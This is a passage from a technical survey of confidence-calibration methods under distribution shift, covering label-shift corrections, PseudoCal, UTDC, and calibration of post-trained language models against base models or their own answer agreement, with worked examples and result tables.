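LaSCal beat the source-fitted temperature on every dataset, but its large gain on CIFAR-100 may come partly from flattening the probabilities. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 equally common classes a probability near 0.01, which removes the class-wise calibration error but makes the probabilities useless. Popordanoska and colleagues report that LaSCal chose a considerably higher temperature on CIFAR-100 than related methods did, and suspect that the optimisation process is the cause. A proper score would show how much of the gain came from this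 flattening.

LaSCal fits only a temperature, so it preserves the model's accuracy but can't apply the bank's correction. It would estimate that 86% of flagged messages are complaints, but no temperature could move their score away from 0.50.

The error estimate needs a fairly large sample. On images of lymph node tissue, it was too high with 1,000 examples and became accurate at around 4,000. Its accuracy also depends on how well the weights are estimated. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, from the same group, compared four weight estimators. On CIFAR-100, RLLS gave the most accurate error estimates, ahead of EM with bias terms, and using the true weights improved them further.

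### Models with no training frequencies

The odds correction needs the old class frequencies $p(k)$, but a general-purpose model may never have trained on those classes. Iqbal and colleagues studied this problem in October and November 2026 with typed decision models. These models take an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of text. Their main example is Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026.

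They replaced the missing frequencies with an "implicit prior", the model's average predicted probability for each class on unlabelled source examples. For financial news, Jev's implicit prior for the neutral class was 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. Across simulated shifts on this dataset, EM still reduced Jev's ECE from 0.107 to 0.089 with the implicit prior, but raised it to 0.172 with the true frequencies. This fits the result by Alexandari and colleagues, since starting from the true frequencies makes EM treat Jev's existing bias as part of the shift.

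For each of five datasets, the researchers created shifts by drawing new class frequencies at random around the training frequencies, then resampling the labelled test examples to match. Over 50 shifts fixed in advance, EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three. The size of the financial news improvement was partly due to chance, because the average over 2,000 shifts was 1.7 points on financial news and 2.0 on hate speech.

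Calibration on labelled source data helped far more. The table gives Jev's mean ECE over 200 shifts.

| Correction | Labels used | Financial news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.107 | 0.271 |
| EM with the implicit prior | None | 0.089 | 0.254 |
| True target frequencies | Target frequencies only | 0.063 | 0.183 |
| Temperature scaling | Source | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Temperature and bias terms, then EM | Source | 0.038 | 0.071 |

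On hate speech, Jev's ECE was still 0.183 after correction with the true target frequencies. Its ECE was already 0.279 on the original test set, so most of the error did not come from the shift. The odds correction adjusts for new frequencies but carries the model's existing errors into the target data. It also can't raise a probability of zero, which Jev gave to the correct answer in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

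Another correction that needs no labels performed much worse. To remove the model's preference for certain answers, it divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives that answer when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". On financial news, it raised Jev's ECE under shift from 0.107 to 0.472.

### When the change is not label shift

These simulations hold $p(x\mid y)$ fixed, but real changes may alter it. Suppose complaints remain at 10% of the bank's messages, but a new product name makes the model flag 37% of ordinary messages instead of 10%. The model again flags 42% of all messages. The confusion matrix and EM both estimate that 40% of messages are complaints, and the odds correction raises the flagged score from 0.50 to 0.86. Only 21% of flagged messages are now complaints, so the correction more than doubles the score's error.

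In their audit of language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab applied EM to the output of Platt scaling fitted on source data and found that EM was unreliable on natural distribution changes. For a judge, label shift would mean that accuracy changes while right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores.

On a true label shift, constructed by lowering the share of right answers by 25 points, EM reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Using the true class ratios instead reduced it to 0.173, so EM achieved about a third of that improvement.

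On the 448 natural transfers between domains, EM worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.023 relative to the judges' raw scores, with a harm rate of 0.49. Platt scaling without EM improved it by 0.052. EM was the only method that worsened the score on average across these transfers, but the average harm is uncertain because the 95% interval for EM's effect ran from −0.050 to +0.088.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that natural changes of domain are not label shift. This is plausible because a judge may give wrong summaries higher scores than wrong mathematics answers. Small samples may also have contributed to their results. In each natural transfer, EM had only 16 unlabelled target scores and Platt scaling had 24 source labels, whereas the constructed shifts used 2,000 target items and 200 source items.

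With more unlabelled data, an engineer can partly test the assumption. Under label shift, the target scores must be a mixture of the source scores for each class:

$$p_t(s)=\sum_k w_k\,p_s(s,k).$$

If no set of weights reproduces the target's distribution of scores, the change is not label shift and the odds correction is unsafe. But a good match can also occur when the change is not label shift. The bank's model has only two possible scores, so the weights for a 40% complaint rate fit the target perfectly in both versions of the example.

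## Building a substitute for labelled target data

Fitting a temperature requires logits and labels, but unlabelled target data provides only the logits. Some methods build a substitute labelled set and fit the temperature on that, instead of reweighting source labels. This works if the model makes errors on the substitute set about as often, and with about the same confidence, as on the target data.

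### Why the model's own predictions can't serve as labels

The simplest substitute is the target data labelled with the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Every prediction then counts as correct. Since only wrong predictions raise the fitted temperature, the log loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and every confidence moves towards 1.

Hu and colleagues recalibrated a model using pseudo-labels for sketches of ImageNet classes, which it classified correctly 34.3% of the time. Its ECE rose from 34.7% to 65.7%, the same as if its confidence were always 100%. Filtering the pseudo-labels first barely helped, as the ECE still rose to 64.3%.

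Pseudo-labels are less damaging when used for training, but still unreliable. In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021), training a final classifier on labelled and pseudo-labelled data improved calibration in two of four tests and worsened it in the other two. Adding Mixup's blended examples improved calibration in all four.

### PseudoCal: mixing pairs of target inputs

PseudoCal, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses blending to produce the missing errors:

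1. Run the model on the target inputs and record its predictions.
2. Take two inputs with different predicted classes and blend them, $x=0.65\,x_i+0.35\,x_j$. For images, this averages the pixels.
3. Label the blend with the predicted class of $x_i$, the dominant input.
4. Run the model on the blend. If it predicts a different class from the label, count an error.
5. Fit $T$ on the blends by ordinary temperature scaling.

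The method needs no source data and no extra training. Suppose the model gives every blend a logit of 4 and, for 70% of blends, predicts the same class as it did for the dominant input. The fitted temperature is then 4.72, the same as for target data on which the model has 70% accuracy and the same logits.

In *Pseudo-Calibration*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024) use the cluster assumption to justify treating changes of predicted class, when inputs are blended, as a substitute for real errors. The assumption is that inputs form clusters and that the boundary between predicted classes runs through the sparse regions between them. Inputs far from the boundary are then usually classified correctly, and most errors occur near it. Blending moves an input towards another cluster, and only inputs near the boundary cross it and change class.

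The preprint tests this link on individual images. It counts a match when the model is right on both the blend and its dominant image, or wrong on both. Across nine tasks, the match rate was 61% to 66%. This is weak evidence, because on the task where accuracy was 80%, the match rate was 63%, and counting every blend as right would have raised it to about 80%. But the temperature doesn't depend on individual matches, only on the numbers of right and wrong predictions at each confidence level being similar for blends and real images.

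Those numbers depend on the mixing ratio. Moving the ratio from near 1 to near 0.5 produces more errors and a higher temperature. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best, and used 0.65 throughout. They needed target labels to measure ECE and find this range, so an engineer with very different data can't be sure that 0.65 is still right.

The choice of pairs also affects calibration. The ECE on the sketches was 45.5% when both images had the same predicted class, compared with 8.4% for pairs from different classes, probably because blends within a class change the prediction too rarely.

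### A cluster that the model gets confidently wrong

The cluster assumption fails when the model mislabels a whole cluster. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 target images into cats and dogs, with a logit of 4 for every image and every blend. In each cluster, 10% of the images lie near the boundary and change class when blended. The accuracy estimated from the blends is therefore 90%, and PseudoCal sets the confidence to 0.90 even if the model has mislabelled a whole cluster.

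Now consider a separate cluster of 300 images, of which the model labels 270 as cats and 30 as dogs.

| What the 300 images show | Right in this cluster | Right among the other 700 | Accuracy | Confidence after PseudoCal | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 270 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Small dogs | 30 | 630 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

If the images show small dogs, the model misclassifies the 270 that lie far from the boundary. Blending doesn't change their predicted class, so PseudoCal counts them as correct. The model's outputs are the same in both rows, so no mixing ratio would give the correct confidence for both.

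Something similar may have happened in one of the published tests, where Hu and colleagues applied PseudoCal to two models on the ImageNet sketches. For the model with 34% accuracy, PseudoCal cut the ECE from 34.7% to 8.4%, close to the 4.4% from a temperature fitted on target labels. For the model with 22% accuracy, it cut the ECE only from 58.9% to 47.8%, while a temperature fitted on target labels reached 5.9%. If this second model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence after correction was still about 70%, so the blends gave far too high an estimate of its accuracy.

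### How much PseudoCal recovered

Most of the tests used models already adapted to the target by training on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. The table shows ECE in per cent. The oracle is a temperature fitted on target labels. Each of the first four rows is an average over three adaptation methods.

| Target | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Oracle | Share recovered |
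|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 11.7 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 57% |
| DomainNet, 126 classes in four styles | 10.5 | 17.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 75% |
| VisDA, simulated to real images | 12.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 80% |
| Office-Home with some classes missing from the target | 11.1 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 65% |
| Street scenes, one label per pixel | 11.9 | – | 10.9 | 2.5 | 11% |

The fourth row includes a change in class frequencies, which PseudoCal handled without estimating class weights. In a test with a different type of network on DomainNet, PseudoCal closed 75% of the gap in ECE, 73% in Brier score and 88% in log loss.

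The exception was the street scenes, where the models had trained only on computer-generated images, with no adaptation to the target. For one of the two sources, PseudoCal left a higher ECE than the source-fitted temperature (5.7% against 4.6%). A model that has never trained on target data may not separate the target into clean clusters, in which case the method's main assumption would hold less well.

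PseudoCal can also make calibration worse when the error is already small. For one adapted model on a small set of office photographs, it raised the ECE from 4.6% to 6.6%. Hu and colleagues warn of this risk and expect the method to fail when there are very few target inputs or when the model's predictions are close to random.

### Corrupting source images to match the target

Another kind of substitute keeps the true source labels and changes the images. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, pixelate the labelled source images at five intensities, giving six sets including the original. They fit a temperature on each set and record the model's average confidence. For a new target, they compute the average confidence and use the temperature from the set with the closest average. If the averages on the six sets are 0.80,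 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.50, a target with an average of 0.67 gets the fourth set's temperature.

The target images don't have to be pixelated. In one illustration they had an elastic distortion, and the pixelated set whose average confidence was closest to the target's also gave the lowest calibration error. A random sample of 100 target images was enough to choose a set, and comparing full confidence distributions worked no better than comparing averages.

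This method works only if two sets with the same average confidence need the same temperature, whatever caused the shift. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while the logits stay at 4, the closest set is still the original one, so the temperature doesn't change when it should.

A simpler version fits one temperature on all six sets pooled, so it works before any target data exists. The figures are ECE in per cent.

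| Target | No correction | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | Closest set | Pooled sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet sketches | 22.3 | 16.1 | 52.2 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| VisDA, average of six adapted models | 22.8 | 23.0 | 27.2 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Office-Home, average of 12 transfers | 14.0 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

Choosing the closest set worked best on the sketches, where the model had not adapted to the target. On Office-Home, it was slightly worse than no correction. In 4 of the 12 transfers, its ECE was identical to that of the source-fitted temperature, so it had probably chosen the original images. The Office-Home models were trained to produce similar features for source and target images. Such training can make a model as confident on the target as on the source without making it as accurate, in which case average confidence no longer reveals the shift. Salvador and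 colleagues did not report results for a temperature fitted on target labels, so the share of its benefit that this method recovered is unknown.

### Starting from an estimate of target accuracy

In *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) estimate the model's accuracy on the target and then work out how that accuracy is distributed over confidence levels, without creating new examples. Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), describes the method in detail and calls it unsupervised target domain calibration (UTDC).

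UTDC sorts the source and target predictions by confidence and divides each into $M$ bins of equal size. It assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin:

$$\tilde a_{t,b}=a_{s,b}\cdot\frac{\tilde A_t}{A_s}.$$

Here $a_{s,b}$ is the source accuracy in bin $b$, $A_s$ the overall source accuracy and $\tilde A_t$ the estimated target accuracy. If the source accuracy is 0.90 overall and 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00 in three bins, a target estimate of 0.60 gives 0.50, 0.63 and 0.67. UTDC then searches for the temperature that brings the target confidences closest to these values:

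$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\frac1M\sum_b\bigl|\tilde a_{t,b}-\mathrm{conf}_{t,b}(T)\bigr|.$$

Most of the tests estimated $\tilde A_t$ from 50 altered copies of the labelled source images, made with crops, flips, blur and similar changes. A straight line fitted to these copies relates the model's accuracy on each copy to that copy's distance from the original data, and the line gives the estimated accuracy on the target at the target's distance. Across four datasets, the average error was 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points.

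The table shows ECE in per cent, computed with equal-sized bins and averaged over three adaptation methods.

| Target | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | UTDC | UTDC with true accuracy | Temperature fitted on target labels | Share recovered by UTDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 15.3 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 56% |
| VisDA | 22.9 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 72% |
| DomainNet | 10.9 | 24.4 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 39% |

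On VisDA, most of the remaining error came from the accuracy estimate. On DomainNet, much of the gap remained even when UTDC used the true accuracy, so its assumption of an equal proportional fall in accuracy was probably less suitable there. In one Office-Home transfer, from product images to ordinary photographs, UTDC gave an ECE of 18.6%, compared with 15.9% without correction and 10.9% with the source-fitted temperature. Using the true accuracy reduced UTDC's ECE only to 12.6%.

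Penso also argues against importance weighting. The adapted models were more accurate on source images than on target images, and weighting didn't remove the gap. On one Office-Home transfer, Penso divided the source images into five groups by their resemblance to the target. The model's accuracy was similar in all five, so giving more weight to the images most like the target would hardly have lowered the estimated accuracy. Over nine transfers with one adaptation method, the average temperature was 1.57 with TransCal, 2.50 with UTDC, and 2.86 when fitted on target labels.

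The thesis concludes that earlier methods "don't work at all", which is too strong. Weighting failed in these tests, but TransCal beat the source-fitted temperature on VisDA in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and in several of its authors' tests.

Penso does not compare UTDC with PseudoCal, and the two methods' results come from different adapted models, so the shares recovered don't show which method is better. UTDC needs labelled source data. The thesis lists calibration without source data as an open problem, although PseudoCal already works in that setting.

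### Retraining with the expectation consistency loss

These methods all leave the model unchanged and fit only a temperature. Dong and colleagues instead retrain the model with an expectation consistency loss, aiming to meet their condition that, at every confidence level, source and target predictions are equally likely to be right.

The method adds a small classifier to the network's internal features and trains it on source labels to estimate the probability that a prediction is right. It then sorts source and target inputs into bins by confidence and compares the average estimates:

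$$L=\sum_b\frac{m_b}{m}\,\bigl|\hat e_{s,b}-\hat e_{t,b}\bigr|.$$

Here $\hat e_{s,b}$ and $\hat e_{t,b}$ are the average estimated probabilities that a prediction in bin $b$ is correct on the source and the target, and $m_b/m$ is the share of target inputs in the bin. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.8, the estimates average 0.80 on the source and 0.55 on the target. The gap of 0.25 adds to the loss, and training reduces the gap by assigning different confidences to inputs with different chances of being classified correctly. The network also still trains on the source labels with the usual log loss.

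Networks train on small batches, which may contain only a few inputs per bin. Random differences between the averages would distort the training signal, much as they inflate ECE on small samples. Dong and colleagues therefore keep running averages for each bin across batches. They also assign each input partly to several bins, so that the loss changes smoothly with confidence.

The method's main weakness is that the extra classifier is trained on source labels but applied to target inputs. If it also misclassifies the small dogs as cats, it rates those predictions as probably correct, and the loss can be zero while the model is badly overconfident. The proof that the loss can be estimated from a moderate sample accounts for sampling noise but not for this error.

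Dong and colleagues compared the methods on three collections of digit images, using two as the source and the third as the target. DRL is an earlier calibration method based on distributionally robust learning, which trains a model to withstand unfavourable shifts. The figures are ECE in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with the share recovered in brackets.

| Network and target | Source-fitted temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | DRL | Expectation consistency loss | Reference with target labels |
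|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 27.7 | 26.9 (3%) | 9.1 (68%) | 22.3 (20%) | 8.5 (70%) | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5, USPS | 22.7 | 21.8 (4%) | 8.9 (65%) | 15.5 (34%) | 8.1 (69%) | 1.5 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 61.3 | 63.7 (−4%) | 52.4 (15%) | 23.7 (62%) | 21.5 (66%) | 1.0 |
| DenseNet40, SVHN | 77.2 | 72.9 (6%) | 64.7 (16%) | 42.0 (46%) | 38.4 (51%) | 0.9 |

These shares are measured against a network trained on target labels rather than a fitted temperature, so they are not directly comparable with those for the adapted models above.

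On MNIST and USPS, retraining with the expectation consistency loss added little over PseudoCal. The two methods were within one percentage point of each other for all three networks tested, and PseudoCal was slightly better in one of the six cases. PseudoCal is therefore more practical for shifts like these, since it only requires running the existing model.

The house numbers in SVHN are a much harder target. If DenseNet40 was overconfident at every level, its uncorrected ECE of 80.8% means fewer than one in five of its predictions were right. Blends labelled with such predictions are a poor guide to the true error rate, consistent with Hu and colleagues' warning about near-random predictions. The expectation consistency loss did far better, but still left LeNet-5 with an ECE of 21.5%. DRL left it with 23.7%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

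Retraining also changes the predictions themselves. Across the nine combinations of network and target, the expectation consistency loss changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points, so an engineer who uses it has to retest the model's accuracy as well as its calibration.

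## Calibrating language models against another model or their own agreement

PseudoCal's blending doesn't carry over to text, because mixing two questions rarely produces another question. Language models offer other signals that need no labels. One comes from the base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text (pre-training) but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). The base model is often better calibrated than the post-trained model, so an engineer can use it as a reference. Another signal is whether a model gives the same answer when asked again.

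### Overconfidence from post-training and from a new domain

Post-training can make a model overconfident even on questions like those the engineer has labels for. This miscalibration involves no shift, and a temperature fitted on source labels can remove much of it. A new domain causes a separate problem, because a temperature that was right for the source becomes wrong for the target. A single ECE measurement can't separate the two causes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) lists the test distribution and the post-training procedure as distinct influences on calibration, though researchers do not yet understand well why they affect it.

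Studies fairly consistently find that post-training worsens calibration. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared base and post-trained models from three families on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and found the post-trained ones worse calibrated in every family. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the problem to reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It argues that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, produces good calibration because it minimises log loss. But supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model poorly calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured an ECE of 14.9% on medical questions after supervised fine-tuning alone, rising to 25.1% after DPO.

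Most tests of reference models fit and evaluate the correction on questions from the same dataset. They show that a base model can replace labels, but not that the correction works in a different domain. An engineer can still use a reference model in a new domain by fitting the correction on unlabelled questions from that domain, if the reference model is calibrated there. Of the methods covered here, only the agreement method described below has been tested by fitting the correction on one language or dataset and applying it to another.

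### DACA: fitting the temperature where two models agree

Luo and colleagues call their method disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). Let $p_i(x)$ be the base model's probability for option $i$ of a multiple-choice question $x$, and $g(x)$ the post-trained model's logits. The obvious approach is to choose the temperature that brings the two sets of probabilities closest together:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\sum_x\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)/T)_i}.$$

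The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be computed without labels. This approach makes the post-trained model underconfident, as in an invented example with 100 two-option questions. The post-trained model always gives its answer a logit of 4, and the base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80.

| Questions | Number | Base probability for the post-trained model's answer | Post-trained model right |
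|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 80 | 0.80 | 72 |
| Models disagree | 20 | 0.20 | 12 |

The base model is right on 72 + 8 = 80 questions, so it is calibrated. On a question where the models agree, the divergence is smallest when the scaled confidence is 0.80, which requires $T=2.89$. On a disagreement, it would be smallest at a confidence of 0.20, but no temperature can take the confidence below 0.5, so the divergence keeps falling however large $T$ gets. Fitting one temperature to all 100 questions gives $T=5.31$ and a confidence of 0.68, the average base probability. The post-trained model's accuracy is 84%, so this fit leaves it underconfident by 16 points.

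The base model's 0.20 is a poor guide here because post-training improved the other model's answers, which are right in 60% of the disagreements. DACA drops these cases from the sum, and the fitted confidence is then 0.80, only 4 points too low.

Luo and colleagues state that if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/k$ on a question with $k$ options, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true for two options but not always for more. Suppose the post-trained logits are 4, 3 and −4, and the base probabilities are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. An infinite temperature would give a third of the probability to the last option, which has almost no probability under either model, so a finite temperature fits better. Disagreements between the models can still push the temperature too high in such cases.

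The main test covered the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject. The figures are average ECE in per cent.

| Model | No correction | DACA | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

DACA beat the labelled fit in three rows, probably because each subject had few labelled questions for fitting. Small test sets may also have inflated every figure in the table. On the medical questions, where one temperature was used for the whole dataset, DACA reduced Llama-3-70B's ECE from 19.8% to 3.5%, and fitting with labels reduced it to 3.6%.

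The reference model can come from another developer. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o is not public, but using any of three small open base models as the reference cut GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. The best calibrated of the three gave the best result.

### DiCal: using the disagreements

DACA fits the temperature only on examples where the models agree, but applies it to all of them. In the example, a confidence of 0.80 is 10 points too low where the models agree and 20 points too high where they disagree. ECE misses most of this miscalibration because the errors partly cancel.

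*DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the cases where the two models disagree. The first version of the method, Dual-Align, reads a prediction from each layer of both networks and finds the layer at which the predictions diverge most sharply. It then fits one temperature to match both the base model's final probabilities and the stability of the base model's predictions through the remaining layers, weighting these two aims by how much the models diverge on each question. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU were as follows.

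| Correction | ECE (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| Matching final probabilities only | 10.3 |
| DACA | 7.8 |
| Matching stability only | 6.1 |
| Final probabilities for agreements, stability for disagreements | 5.5 |
| Dual-Align | 2.9 |
| Temperature fitted on labels | 1.5 |

Dual-Align closed 86% of the gap between no correction and the labelled fit, while DACA closed 32%. The advantage was much smaller on two Qwen2.5 models, where ECE fell from 10.3% to 9.4% and from 11.0% to 9.2%. The layer search may matter little. Always starting three-quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 2.4% with the search in the same test, and results varied by about half a percentage point between runs.

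The revised method, DiCal, uses a separate temperature when the two models' answers differ. It adds the base model's probabilities for the two answers to estimate the chance that either is right, then multiplies the sum by the post-trained answer's share of the support in the later layers. If the base model gives 0.50 to its own answer and 0.20 to the other, and the post-trained answer has 60% of the support in the later layers, the target confidence is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. On MMLU with Qwen3.5-9B, DiCal cut the ECE from 13.8% to 0.7%.

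### A base model is not calibrated everywhere

For free-form answers, Tan and colleagues feed the post-trained model's answer to the base model and use the average probability the base model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence, without a temperature. To save compute, a variant learns a linear map from the post-trained model's last layer to the base model's, so that the base model needn't run on each new answer.

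How well this worked depended on the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the base model's score had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.173 uncorrected and 0.023 with a temperature fitted on labels. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, its ECE was 0.246 and 0.296, compared with 0.046 and 0.091 with the fitted temperature. The method closed 94% of the gap between the uncorrected and label-fitted ECE on TriviaQA, but only about half on the other two datasets. Success in one domain therefore doesn't show that the same reference will work in another.

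Reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, are even harder to calibrate. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) scored the outputs of five Qwen3 reasoning models with their base versions. On school mathematics, where the reasoning models were right 81% to 95% of the time, the base probabilities of the final answers had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.81. Scoring the whole response reduced the error to 0.40, but across all the datasets these scores ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. The base models had probably seen little text like these long solutions. The experiment used base probabilities directly, so it doesn't show how a temperature fitted by DACA would perform.

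### Correcting contradictions between two models

A reference can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the model it corrects. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two forecasters who estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The stronger forecaster gives 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the rest, an average of 40%. The weaker one always gives 50% and is known to be calibrated, so half of the investments must double, and the stronger one's forecasts are too low on average.

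The correction makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. Under the Brier score, this means finding the two probabilities that average 0.50 and have the smallest squared distance from 0.10 and 0.70. They are 0.20 and 0.80. Let $a$ and $b$ be the true rates in the two groups, so that $a+b=1$. The Brier score falls by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.1-a)^2-(0.2-a)^2+(0.7-b)^2-(0.8-b)^2\bigr]=0.1(a+b)-0.09=0.01,$$

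whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The general theorem guarantees that the expected proper score falls by at least the distance moved, measured by the divergence that belongs to that score. A guaranteed improvement exists if and only if the two models' outputs contradict each other.

The guarantee doesn't cover ECE. If both true rates are 0.50, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.35 to 0.34, but the ECE stays at 0.30. The correction also doesn't help when the outputs are already consistent. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.70 average 0.50, so the method would leave them unchanged even if both true rates were 0.50.

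If the reference is miscalibrated, Kong and colleagues subtract a penalty from the guaranteed gain that grows with the square root of the reference's calibration error. In the example, the correction leaves the Brier score unchanged if only 45% of the investments double. If 40% do, it raises the score by 0.01, so a shift that makes the reference wrong by 10 percentage points would replace the guaranteed gain with a loss of the same size.

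They tested the method with base models as references on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice benchmark. The figures are ECE in per cent.

| Model | Base model's own ECE | No correction | DACA | Contradiction method | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

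The best calibrated reference, Llama's base model, gave the weakest result. It gave low confidence to an unusually large share of answers, which Kong and colleagues take as a sign that it carried less useful information. A low ECE alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reference. For Qwen3-8B, DACA had a much higher ECE than the contradiction method but a marginally better Brier score (0.1225 against 0.1236).

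### Learning confidence from pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues use agreement instead of a reference. Measuring it well for one question can take dozens of samples, but their method, binary agreement for self-consistency calibration (BASC), asks each calibration question only twice and pools the results:

1. Choose a score for the model's answer. This can be its token probability, or the output of a logistic regression trained to predict from the model's internal state whether a second answer will match.
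2. On separate questions, generate an answer and a second, independent one, and record 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Fit an isotonic regression from the score to these records.

If 50 questions have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first on 30 of them, the corrected confidence is 0.60. A new question then needs only one answer. The version with a trained score used 400 unlabelled questions and 800 responses.

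With enough questions, the confidence becomes calibrated to the probability of agreement, whatever score the engineer starts with. The error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many questions. This guarantee doesn't cover correctness. Let $C$ be the confidence, $S$ the probability that another answer would match, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right. Then

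$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

BASC controls the first term on the right. The second, the gap between agreeing and being right, depends on the model and the questions.

Without a shift, ECE averaged over 36 model-dataset combinations was 0.197 for token probabilities, 0.069 after BASC corrected them, and 0.083 with the trained score. The same procedure with true labels reached 0.051.

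The shift tests covered eight transfers between groups of languages, two between mathematics datasets and six between question-answering datasets. The table gives average ECE.

| Confidence | Languages | Mathematics | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
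| BASC with a trained score | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement over 100 samples on the target | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

On mathematics, correcting the token probabilities made them worse, raising the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.153. The isotonic fit had learned how token probability related to agreement on one dataset, and that relation was different on the other. The trained score avoided this harm but gained almost nothing, with a Brier score of 0.126. The shift roughly doubled its ECE, which was 0.046 when the calibration and test questions came from the same mathematics dataset.

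In question answering, most of the error came from something other than transferring the agreement rate. Even 100 fresh samples per target question left an ECE of 0.141, so a perfect transfer would have improved little on 0.157. These tests include no correction fitted on source labels, so the share recovered can't be calculated from them. An engineer who can send target questions to the model could more simply collect new pairs of answers to those questions and refit.

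### When the reference shares the model's errors

A base model and its post-trained version learned from much of the same text, so they may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose they agree on a group of answers, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.90, but only half are right. DACA would then set the post-trained model's confidence near 0.90. The contradiction method makes no correction if the post-trained model also gives them 0.90. Unlabelled questions can't reveal the error, for the same reason that no method could distinguish the two identical-looking targets.

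Agreement has the same weakness, and more samples don't fix it. When a model repeats a wrong answer, as gpt-4.1 often did in Ding's tests, BASC would learn to report high confidence in that answer. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC inherits consistent errors.

Shared errors don't always ruin the correction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Luo and colleagues asked the models whether a given answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. DACA cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 31.0% to 5.2%. A reference from a different developer might share fewer errors, but the GPT-4o experiment didn't measure this. When nothing is known about the reference, Kong and colleagues suggest checking it more directly by labeling a small sample and comparing the two models' calibration on it before fitting anything.

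## What a handful of target labels buys

An engineer who has labelled a small target sample can also fit the correction directly on it. The sample must represent the target, but this method needs no assumption about how the target differs from the source. However, accuracy measured on a few labels is noisy.

### A biased fit and a noisy fit

The earlier model, which gives every prediction a logit of 4, was right 90% of the time on the source and is right 70% of the time on the target, so the old temperature leaves its confidence 20 points too high. This error is a bias, so more source labels would not reduce it. If the engineer refits the temperature on $n$ target labels, the new confidence equals the share of the $n$ labeled predictions that are right. It is correct on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3/n}$.

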